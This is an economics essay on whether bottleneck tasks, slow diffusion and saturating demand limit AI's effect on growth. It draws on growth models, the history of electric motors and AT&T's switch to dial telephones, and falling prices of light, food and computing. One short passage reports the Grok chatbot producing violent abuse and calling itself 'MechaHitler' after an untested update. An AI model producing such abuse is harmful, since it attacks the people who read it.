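# Do demand and bottleneck tasks limit how fast AI capabilities turn into transformative impact?

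## How AI capabilities turn into economic growth

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, and living standards by GDP per person. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, starts from the fact that GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The long-run rate stayed the same even as electric light, combustion engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet arrived.

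People who study AI disagree sharply about whether it will break this pattern. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who discuss that figure in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and many other economists expect less. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. Doubts about the technology explain only part of the gap. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they doubt that it will carry over into GDP.

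Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the usual threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the world economy's recent growth rate and would double output every two to three years. In growth theory, the phrase can also mean growth whose rate keeps rising. "Transformative impact" is a looser term for economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, measured mainly by growth in output per person.

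### Labour that investment can buy

In growth models, an economy produces output from labour, capital (machines, buildings and tools) and ideas. Davidson calls capital an accumulable input because more output leaves more to invest, and investment buys more capital. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory. Duplicating every factory and its workforce doubles output without any new ideas, and improving the ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

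For most of history, population could accumulate too, because more output meant more food, which supported more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson thinks this loop helps explain why world economic growth rose from about 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent over thousands of years, and then to 3 percent in a few hundred. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richer countries, where families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth became steady. The ancient data are poor, and Davidson concedes that they cannot rule out a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

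AI that can do a worker's job would restore the feedback loop. An economy cannot double its supply of trained engineers in a year, but it can buy more chips and run more copies of a program. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes the fullest version of this argument.

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation allows for diminishing returns to research, meaning that each further advance in a field tends to need more research effort than the last. From estimates for the US economy, they assume that doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by about 25 percent. Suppose output doubles and the economy spends the extra in the same proportions as before. Physical inputs, including AI workers, then double, and so does research effort. If doubling the physical inputs is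 enough on its own to double output again, the 25 percent productivity gain raises output to 2.5 times its previous level. Each round of investment then funds a larger one, and growth accelerates. Growth still accelerates if returns to physical inputs are somewhat weaker, as long as doubling those inputs raises output by more than 60 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu then leave out research and estimate how much growth would come from adding AI workers while technology stays fixed. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and use hardware prices from around 2023, which puts the cost of an AI worker at roughly $15,000. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if the economy saves a fifth of its income, as Western countries have often done. This result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs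 $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produces to grow that fast. Falling chip prices make such growth more plausible, but the cost of robot bodies, which the calculation omits, makes it less so. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy.

The whole argument depends on that condition, because a machine that can do most of a worker's job but needs a person for the rest does not turn labour into something that investment can buy.

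### Why slow tasks hold output back

A task is one step in producing a good, service or idea, and can be done by people or machines. Building a house takes drawings, permits, foundations and wiring, so unlimited free drawings are not enough to build one. A bottleneck task limits total output however well people or machines do the other tasks. The textbook example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because its rubber seals (the O-rings) turned brittle in the cold, although the rest of the craft was sound.

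How much a bottleneck task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, or sigma, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If sigma is above 1, enough of one task can make up for a lack of another, but if it is below 1, output stays limited even when some tasks are available in unlimited amounts.

Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks, done in amounts *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. When sigma is 0.5, output is 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*). If the first task becomes 10 times more productive, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or 1.8 times what it was. If the first task becomes infinitely productive, 1/*a* falls to zero and output is 2, so all gains beyond the first tenfold improvement add only another 10% to output. When sigma is 1, output is the square root of *ab*. The tenfold improvement then multiplies output by 3.2, and output keeps growing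 without limit as the first task becomes more productive.

The general formula is (*a*^r/2 + *b*^r/2)^(1/r), where r is 1 − 1/sigma. The table shows how far output rises for several values of sigma. In the last column, workers who used to do the first task can move to the second.

| Sigma | First task 10 times more productive | First task infinitely productive | Infinitely productive, and workers move |
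|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2/3 | 2.3 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit | no limit |

This table covers much of the disagreement between economists and AI forecasters. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones tells Davidson that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50 percent. Davidson answers that the gain would be fourfold, assuming a sigma of two thirds. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports Charles Jones's illustrative figure of 19 percent for AI that replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs. In the formula, Benjamin Jones's figure corresponds to a sigma of about 0.37 and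 Charles Jones's to about 0.2.

The two low answers also hold only if the freed workers add nothing elsewhere. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of an assembly line on which machines take over half of the steps. If the displaced workers retrain and join the workers on the other half, the line runs twice as fast, even when no step can make up for another. Retraining takes time, so the third column is closer to the short run and the fourth to the long run.

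The right value of sigma is harder to settle. Erdil and Besiroglu use published estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, whereas Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the United States. Both choices are based on how earlier machines replaced workers, which may be a poor guide to AI.

In the same example, each task starts with a cost share, or share of total spending, of 50 percent. With sigma at 0.5, a tenfold gain in the first task cuts its relative price a hundredfold, so its cost share drops to 9 percent. Further gains in that task then raise output less, because a 1 percent gain in any task raises output by roughly 1 percent times that task's cost share. Doubling the first task from 10 to 20 adds less than 5 percent to output.

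The Baumol effect is this process at the scale of a whole economy. Activities whose productivity grows slowly rise in relative price, take a growing share of spending and pull down overall growth. The economist William Baumol analyzed live entertainment and other work that is hard to speed up. Agriculture shows the opposite pattern. Benjamin Jones points out that it shrank from about half of the US economy to a couple of percent because farmers became so productive.

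### From levels to growth rates

Every figure in the table is a one-off rise in the level of output, and the growth rate it implies depends on how long the rise takes. Moll and Imas recommend estimating the level first and then the time, because people who reason directly about growth rates tend to underestimate how large a change they are predicting. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year, and after another 15 years at that rate it is a hundred times as rich as it was at the start. Because growth starts from about 2 percent today, it must exceed these averages in the later years.

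The speed of diffusion therefore matters as much as the size of the gain. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to widespread, intensive use. The fourfold rise at a sigma of 0.5 amounts to growth of 9.7 percent a year if it is spread over 15 years, close to what Amodei describes, and 3.5 percent a year if it is spread over 40 years.

Sustained growth of 30 percent a year is hard to picture. Twenty-five years of it would multiply income about 700 times (Benjamin Jones rounds the doubling time and gets 1,000), and average US income today is only about 100 times the level below which people starve. Jones finds a single decade of such growth easier to believe, though even that would make people almost fourteen times richer.

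### Four limits

A capable technology can fail to speed up growth for four reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all result in disappointing GDP growth.

Some tasks may stay with people. Robots may be too clumsy for a job, a court or hospital may insist on human supervision, or a system may make enough mistakes that someone has to check its work. Customers may also want a person, as chess audiences do even though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think customers' preferences would protect 5 to 10 percent of tasks, too few to prevent an enormous rise in output. They worry more about unreliable AI, and grant that explosive growth might well not happen if it left a quarter of tasks with people and sigma were about a third. Benjamin Jones adds that some tasks scale badly even when machines do them. For example, putting more self-driving cars on the same roads does not get anyone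 across town sooner.

Adoption may be slow because firms have to redesign their work and buy new equipment, regulators have to approve the changes, and people whose skills or assets lose value will resist. Slow adoption need not reduce the final gain, but it would lower the growth rate. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output, if it took 80 years, would mean growth of about 12 percent a year, which is well short of explosive.

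Spending may move away from whatever AI makes cheap, even if there is no bottleneck in production. AI may do a task completely, at almost no cost, and households may still want only a little more of the result. They would then spend their money on other things. Moll and Imas expect much of it to go to services that people value because a person provides them, and to goods that depend on scarce physical inputs. Automating one more production step does not help with this, but new products that people badly want might. Davidson suggests treatments that greatly extend life as an example.

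People may not have enough money to buy what AI can produce. If AI replaces workers faster than they find other work, income moves from wages to the owners of machines, who may spend less of it, and firms will not invest to make goods they cannot sell. Growth models mostly assume that this problem does not arise. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of those models, assumes in most of its analysis that markets clear and every worker has a job, but notes that this may stop being a safe assumption if wages fall a lot.

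Moll and Imas say double-digit growth also requires AI to automate research and development, and AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the economy's value. The optimists' general answer to the limits relies on automated research.

### Automating the bottlenecks

Besiroglu argues to Clancy that bottlenecks attract efforts to remove them. If physical work holds output back, its price rises, and investors and researchers (many of them by then AI systems) turn to automating it. The gains can also grow as automation spreads. Suppose machines do a fraction f of tasks and are infinitely productive at them, workers move to the rest, and sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Output is then 1/(1 − f)² times its starting level. Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 25 times the starting level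 to 100 times. With a steady pace of automation, growth would therefore look unimpressive for decades and then become very fast, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu find it hard to construct a story in which AI automates everything and growth never explodes.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes infinitely productive machines. If AI supplies only nine times the human input on each task, output can rise tenfold at most, even if AI can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. Chip production has to grow enormously before the economy can reach the later stages of the curve.

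Formal models differ on how much bottleneck tasks limit growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that growth can stay steady even with near-complete automation of goods and services, and that bottleneck tasks can also prevent an explosion in research. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, automation outpaces the Baumol effect, and f approaches 100 percent even though sigma is below 1. This result describes the long run and doesn't establish whether getting there takes fifteen years or a hundred. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in its simulation model GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

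Clancy objects that all of this has been true for a century, yet growth did not speed up. Wages rose, which increased the reward for automating expensive work, and companies spent far more on research. To explain why growth stayed steady, Clancy supposes that machines take over 1 percent of the tasks in innovation each year, freeing workers for the rest, while new ideas become 1 percent harder to find. The two changes cancel out, and growth holds at 2 percent.

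Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small segment of production and needed costly changes around them, whereas a system that can do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once. It is also far easier to buy more computing power than to hire more inventors. Dominic Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model raise productivity across all tasks, while in practice firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Charles Jones allows that growth may well accelerate, but argues that the large gains will be delayed because the vast majority of bottlenecks must be removed first.

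Clancy and Besiroglu agree that growth can become explosive only if machines either take over tasks much faster than they did in the twentieth century or take over all of them. But Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Both estimates assume AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now.

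## Why electric motors and computers took decades to raise productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had also done little for productivity in its first decades. Factories gained much from electric motors only after their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Many people reason from David's example when they predict that AI will raise growth slowly.

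### Electric power in factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. Shafts and belts wasted power over long distances, so owners built several storeys high and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. The whole system had to turn even to run a single machine.

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began selling electricity in New York in 1882. Around 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from David's paper in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Even if motors had doubled output at one in twenty factories, manufacturing output would have risen by only 5 percent, spread over nearly two decades. The IMF (2025) makes the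 same point about steam, which at first powered too little of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

Most factories that bought electric motors early used them to replace the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts. Some then divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor. This saved fuel but left the building and the order of work much as before, so productivity barely rose. The large gains came with "unit drive", a motor for each machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine for repair while the others ran.

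David gives several reasons for the delay. The steam-powered factories still worked, and tearing them down did not pay. Electricity from utilities did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917, and few architects and engineers knew how to design for unit drive. The industries that electrified early, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, were expanding and building new plants anyway.

By about 1920, some forty years after the first power stations, electric motors supplied half of the mechanical power in factories. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year in the 1910s and by about 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David attributes about half of this acceleration to the growth in electric motor capacity.

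David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to the new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. They also point to higher wages, which gave employers more reason to economize on workers. Wages rose after the First World War cut off immigration from Europe. The timing of the boom therefore depended partly on the labour market as well as on the slow redesign of factories.

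### The computer boom and its end

Computers also took decades to raise productivity, and the gain was smaller. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, while companies bought more and more computers. It then grew by almost 3 percent a year until about 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the acceleration during the 1990s to information technology. Part of that came from making computers and chips more efficiently, and the rest from using them.

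Some of the best evidence for the role of reorganization comes from Europe, where productivity did not speed up as it did in the United States. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared companies operating in the same European countries. American multinationals got more output from their computers than other multinationals did. Workplaces also got more output from their computers after an American company took them over, but not after a takeover by another foreign company. The economists attributed most of the American advantage to how companies hired, promoted and rewarded staff. Access to the technology cannot explain the difference, because all the companies could buy the same machines.

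Reorganization also distorts the statistics. A company that spends a year redesigning its warehouses and training staff is investing, but national accounts mostly record the wages and omit the resulting asset. Measured productivity is too low while companies build these assets and too high when they benefit from them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. When they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

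In a later paper, David argued that mismeasurement, inflated expectations and slow reorganization could all help explain the Solow paradox, because a shift to a new general-purpose technology tends to produce all three. The inflated expectations matter as much as the delay. At its peak, the computer boom added about one and a half percentage points to annual productivity growth, and it lasted less than ten years. Growth fell back to roughly 1.5 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown was strongest in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, as one would expect if companies had gained from reorganizing once and had no equally large gain to follow.

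### Ninety years to automate a telephone call

Motors and computers have thousands of uses in factories and offices, which makes it hard to see what delays any one use. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines a single task at a single company, connecting telephone calls at AT&T. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system from the 1880s to the 1980s. In its early decades, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard.

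Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but when AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found that the equipment saved little money and did not improve service. Human operators were fast and accurate, but their work became harder as networks grew, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible pairs of callers. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators.

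In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to automate local calls in large cities, and its engineers expected this to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. AT&T's first dial telephones came into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switched to dial in 1978.

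AT&T had few of the usual reasons to delay automation. It had ample capital, made its own equipment and faced little competition after 1913, and regulators' rules on profits encouraged it to invest in machinery. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the main obstacle before 1919, apart from the immature technology, was that almost everything else in the business depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped customers who were lost. Telephone sets, directories and prices were all designed for a system in which an operator answered each call.

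Replacing operators therefore meant changing much of the company. AT&T had to rewire exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, issue new telephones and directories, and teach customers to dial. It also had to ask regulators to approve new prices, because its costs had shifted from wages to equipment. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had only digits. AT&T matched letters to the digits so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name.

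In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a department works more cheaply if it uses the same kind of technology as the task it depends on. Suppose one unit of a department's work costs $85 while both the department and the switchboard are manual, and that $15 of savings comes from the match between them. Automating the switchboard alone saves $10 but loses the $15, so the cost rises to $90. Automating both lowers it to $65, but the company must pay to convert every department. If conversion is expensive, the company does best to change nothing, even though the machine does its own task more cheaply than people do. Once the machines become cheap or good enough, it does best to convert everything.

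This explains the first thirty years better than the sixty that followed, since by the 1920s AT&T had a standard procedure for converting an exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the later delay mostly to scale. Automatic switching paid off in big cities, where manual switching was most complicated, and much less in small rural exchanges. It spread as the equipment improved and towns grew. In the smaller cities that changed over before 1940, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose. The remaining operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

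The switchboard was a bottleneck task, and AT&T knew it by the early 1900s. Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks attract the effort needed to remove them, and this one did, but the effort took decades. Feigenbaum and Gross also give examples of technologies that spread quickly because they required few other changes. Farmers could plant hybrid corn with much the same methods as before, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganizing medicine.

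### Are adoption delays getting shorter?

The widest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The data do not record when each country began to use each technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the country's usage curve. In their model, use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have started recently. They used American data to fix the general shape of the curve for each technology and then estimated a starting date for every other country.

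For steam and motor ships, dated to a 1788 patent, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Across all technologies, the average lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010) and the median was 35. About a third of the estimates were unusable, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. A technology invented a decade later had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and this trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it.

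The 47-year average measures how late a technology arrives in a typical country, which is not rich, rather than how long the leading economies take to use it well. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but the productivity gain did not come until the 1920s.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of their estimates.

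| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In advanced economies, the estimated lag roughly halves with each century that passes before a technology appears, and it falls faster in developing ones. Some of this decline comes from the method. Data that end in 2003 cannot contain a fifty-year lag for something invented in 1983, so slow-spreading recent inventions are missing. Fink and colleagues also date 4G from its first commercial service but solar power from a laboratory cell, which by itself makes 4G seem to spread faster. Still, the decline is large and also appears among older technologies, so most of it is probably real.

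Technologies that reach developing economies sooner are not always used more intensively there. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, later inventions arrived with shorter delays but had larger gaps in intensity of use. Mobile networks are an exception, since developing economies use 2G and 4G more intensively than advanced economies do, partly because many people there never had a landline.

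### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this history to compare AI to electricity. They divide the path from a capability to its economic effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the first does not remove the delays in the others. In slides for the World Bank on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold over decades.

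Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so their view does not depend on AI progress stalling. They say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, leaving steps that regulation or other outside constraints hold back. In law, they expect competition to absorb part of any gain, since cheaper legal work can lead both sides to do more of it.

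Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to change their habits. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users first had access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose sharply after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. This weakens the example, because a change to the product removed the need for millions of people to learn anything.

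The sharpest disagreement is over how far AI capabilities will go. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters whose *AI 2027* scenario has AI soon taking over AI research. They expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that today's judgements about its limits become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI system's design does not remove obstacles outside the system, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

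The AI Futures Project also doubts that people are as cautious as the thesis requires. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok on the social network X began calling itself "MechaHitler" and producing violent abuse. X took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The episode shows that embarrassing errors do not stop people from using a convenient product. It is weak evidence about hospitals or banks, where mistakes lead to lawsuits and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest.

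*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this inference, arguing that AI may have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because someone who expects growth to accelerate late also expects the early years to look ordinary. Slow adoption so far therefore does little to distinguish the two views. A better test is to ask which of the delays that held back electric motors and computers would also affect AI.

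### Three ways AI could spread faster

AI reaches its users over existing networks and devices, so a company can start using a new model on the day of its release. Electrification had to wait for power stations, wiring and motors, and AT&T spent decades installing switches one exchange at a time. The short lags for the internet and the long ones for solar power, which needs physical installation, fit this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery removes one delay, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They may be underestimating the speedup for work done entirely on computers, but their view seems about right for work that also needs robots, laboratories or new buildings.

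Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own adoption. Much of AT&T's work before 1919 was intellectual, such as designing a numbering system, writing procedures, changing the accounts and training staff. AI can already do much of this kind of work, including writing the software that connects a new system to old records. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, that lowers the cost of converting each department. If one system can also take over many connected tasks at once, a company no longer has to choose between an expensive full conversion and a partial one that loses money. Adoption could therefore look stalled for years and then happen quickly.

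AI could have done some of the tasks on AT&T's list, such as drafting the application for new telephone rates, but it could not have approved the application. Customers would still have had to accept dialling their own calls, and someone would still have had to rewire the buildings. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which suggests that adoption still took skilled people. If AI takes over most of the intellectual work and people do the rest, the delay should shrink considerably but not disappear. If it fell from 40 years to 25, a fourfold rise in output over that period would mean growth of 5.7 percent a year instead of 3.5 percent, which is much faster but far from explosive.

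The other shortcut is to start new companies that have nothing to reorganize. This fits David's finding that the early electrifiers were mostly industries building new plants. But new telephone companies with better machines did not displace AT&T. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market, and a few installed Strowger's switches years before AT&T did. AT&T bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its network, which left their customers unable to call most of the people they knew. By 1932, AT&T served nearly 80 percent of American telephones.

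Online retail is a closer parallel to AI. Amazon began selling books online in 1995 with no shops to convert, and its customers soon had the necessary computers and connections. Thirty years later, online sales made up about 16 percent of American retail. Amazon and its rivals had to build warehouses and delivery networks, which a company selling AI-written software or legal advice does not need. Such a company could grow much faster, but in law, medicine and banking it would still need a licence, someone to take responsibility for mistakes, and clients willing to leave the firm they already trust.

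## Light, food and computing power after their prices collapsed

A technology can spread quickly and still add little to growth, because people may want only a little more of whatever it makes cheap. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a product's price falls to a tenth of its old level and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy about three times as much and spend about two thirds less.

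As the product's cost share shrinks, each further improvement adds less to GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, a second tenfold price cut adds about a third as much to output as the first. The arithmetic is similar for a bottleneck task with sigma below 1, but this slowdown happens even if machines do every step of production.

### Light

Artificial light has one of the longest records of any product whose price collapsed. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned firewood and lamp oil and measured their light with a light meter, as the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes. He also estimated how long people had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours, which is what a 60-watt bulb gives in just under an hour and a half. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his results as 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in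 1992, a 45,000-fold fall in under two centuries.

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, used records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity to estimate how much light people in Britain consumed. The table gives prices in pounds of the year 2000. The last column is price times use, divided by average income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Share of income |
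|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

For the first half of the nineteenth century, light took a growing share of income even as it became cheaper. Gas reached the middle classes from the 1840s and kerosene reached poorer households from the 1860s. Fouquet and Pearson think that better light then let people do more after dark, such as work, study and meet friends. They estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light peaked at about 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below 1 around 1900 and has stayed below 1 since. A 10 percent rise in income went with about 33 percent more light in the 1880s, but only 3 percent more by 2000.

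The individual elasticity estimates are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson discarded some results for the 1850s and 1860s because they implied that people bought much less light as they grew richer. But the raw figures for the twentieth century support the same conclusion, since the price fell 100-fold and income rose fivefold, while use rose only about 50-fold.

British use of light per person rose about 12,000-fold from its 1800 level, and total use, which also reflects population growth, rose about 43,000-fold. The economist Luis Garicano, who uses light to argue that human demand has limits, gives a much lower figure. In a remark reproduced in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), he writes that we use maybe 100 times more light than in 1800, not 40,000 times. Fouquet and Pearson's earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), gives a 6,500-fold rise in British use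 per person. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* gives a rise of nearly 2,000-fold by 2010, which is still about twenty times Garicano's figure. A hundredfold rise from the British level of 1800 would give each person one 60-watt bulb for 26 minutes a day.

Garicano's number may describe a different group. Econlife reports that a middle-class urban household in 1800 spent about 4 percent of its income on light, and that people now spend less than 1 percent for about 100 times as much light. Such a household burned far more candles than the average person did, and the comparison may leave out lighting in streets, shops and offices.

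Garicano's conclusion still holds after the correction. Demand for light kept growing, but more slowly than the price fell, and light almost disappeared from household budgets. If light had become free in 2000, the average Briton would have saved 0.2 percent of income.

### Food

People cannot eat fifty times as much food as their grandparents did, though they can use fifty times as much light. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021, but the population more than doubled, so output per American rose by only about a quarter. Food's share of the average family's spending fell from about 43 percent in 1901 to 13 percent in 2002–03, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys.

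Families spent some of the savings on better and more convenient food. Farms now receive about 16 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food, and the rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants, where much of the work still needs people. Doubling farm productivity in 1900 would have freed about a fifth of the workforce, while doubling it today would free resources worth at most about 1 percent of GDP.

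### Computing power

Computing power became cheaper even faster than light. Jones calculates that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s. Yet in one of his charts, computers' share of American value added rises until about 2000, in the middle of the boom that briefly resolved the Solow paradox, and then declines. Recall's summary of one of his lectures puts the peak at just under 4.5 percent and the current share at around 3 percent. The level depends on the definition, and a chart in Jones (2025) that uses all of GDP as the base has an axis that runs only from 2 to 3.2 percent.

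Jones attributes the decline to bottleneck tasks. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Saturated demand is another possible explanation, at least for entertainment. The economist Eli Dourado estimates that he has access to one million to ten million times as much content as in his childhood. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* reports that he doubts another millionfold increase would change his life much.

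A falling share is consistent with both explanations, because in each case purchases rise by less than prices fall. Which one is right matters for AI. If people already have as much video as they can watch, cheaper computing will not make them watch more. But if companies buy little computing power because a person has to direct it, they would want much more once AI could do the directing. Computing's share of the economy could then rise again, as light's did once gas gave people new reasons to buy it.

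### Why demand speeds up and then slows down

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen found a similar rise and fall in American cotton textiles, steel and cars over periods of up to two centuries. In the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers grew. An industry adds workers only if its sales grow faster than its output per worker, so demand for cloth must have risen faster than its price fell. In the twentieth century, productivity kept rising and textile jobs disappeared. Steel jobs began to decline later, and car jobs later still.

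Bessen's explanation is that people put very different values on the possible uses of a product. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and each price cut made many new purchases affordable. Once wardrobes were full, only the least valuable uses remained, and further price cuts added few sales. Demand can therefore change from elastic to inelastic even if technical progress continues at the same pace.

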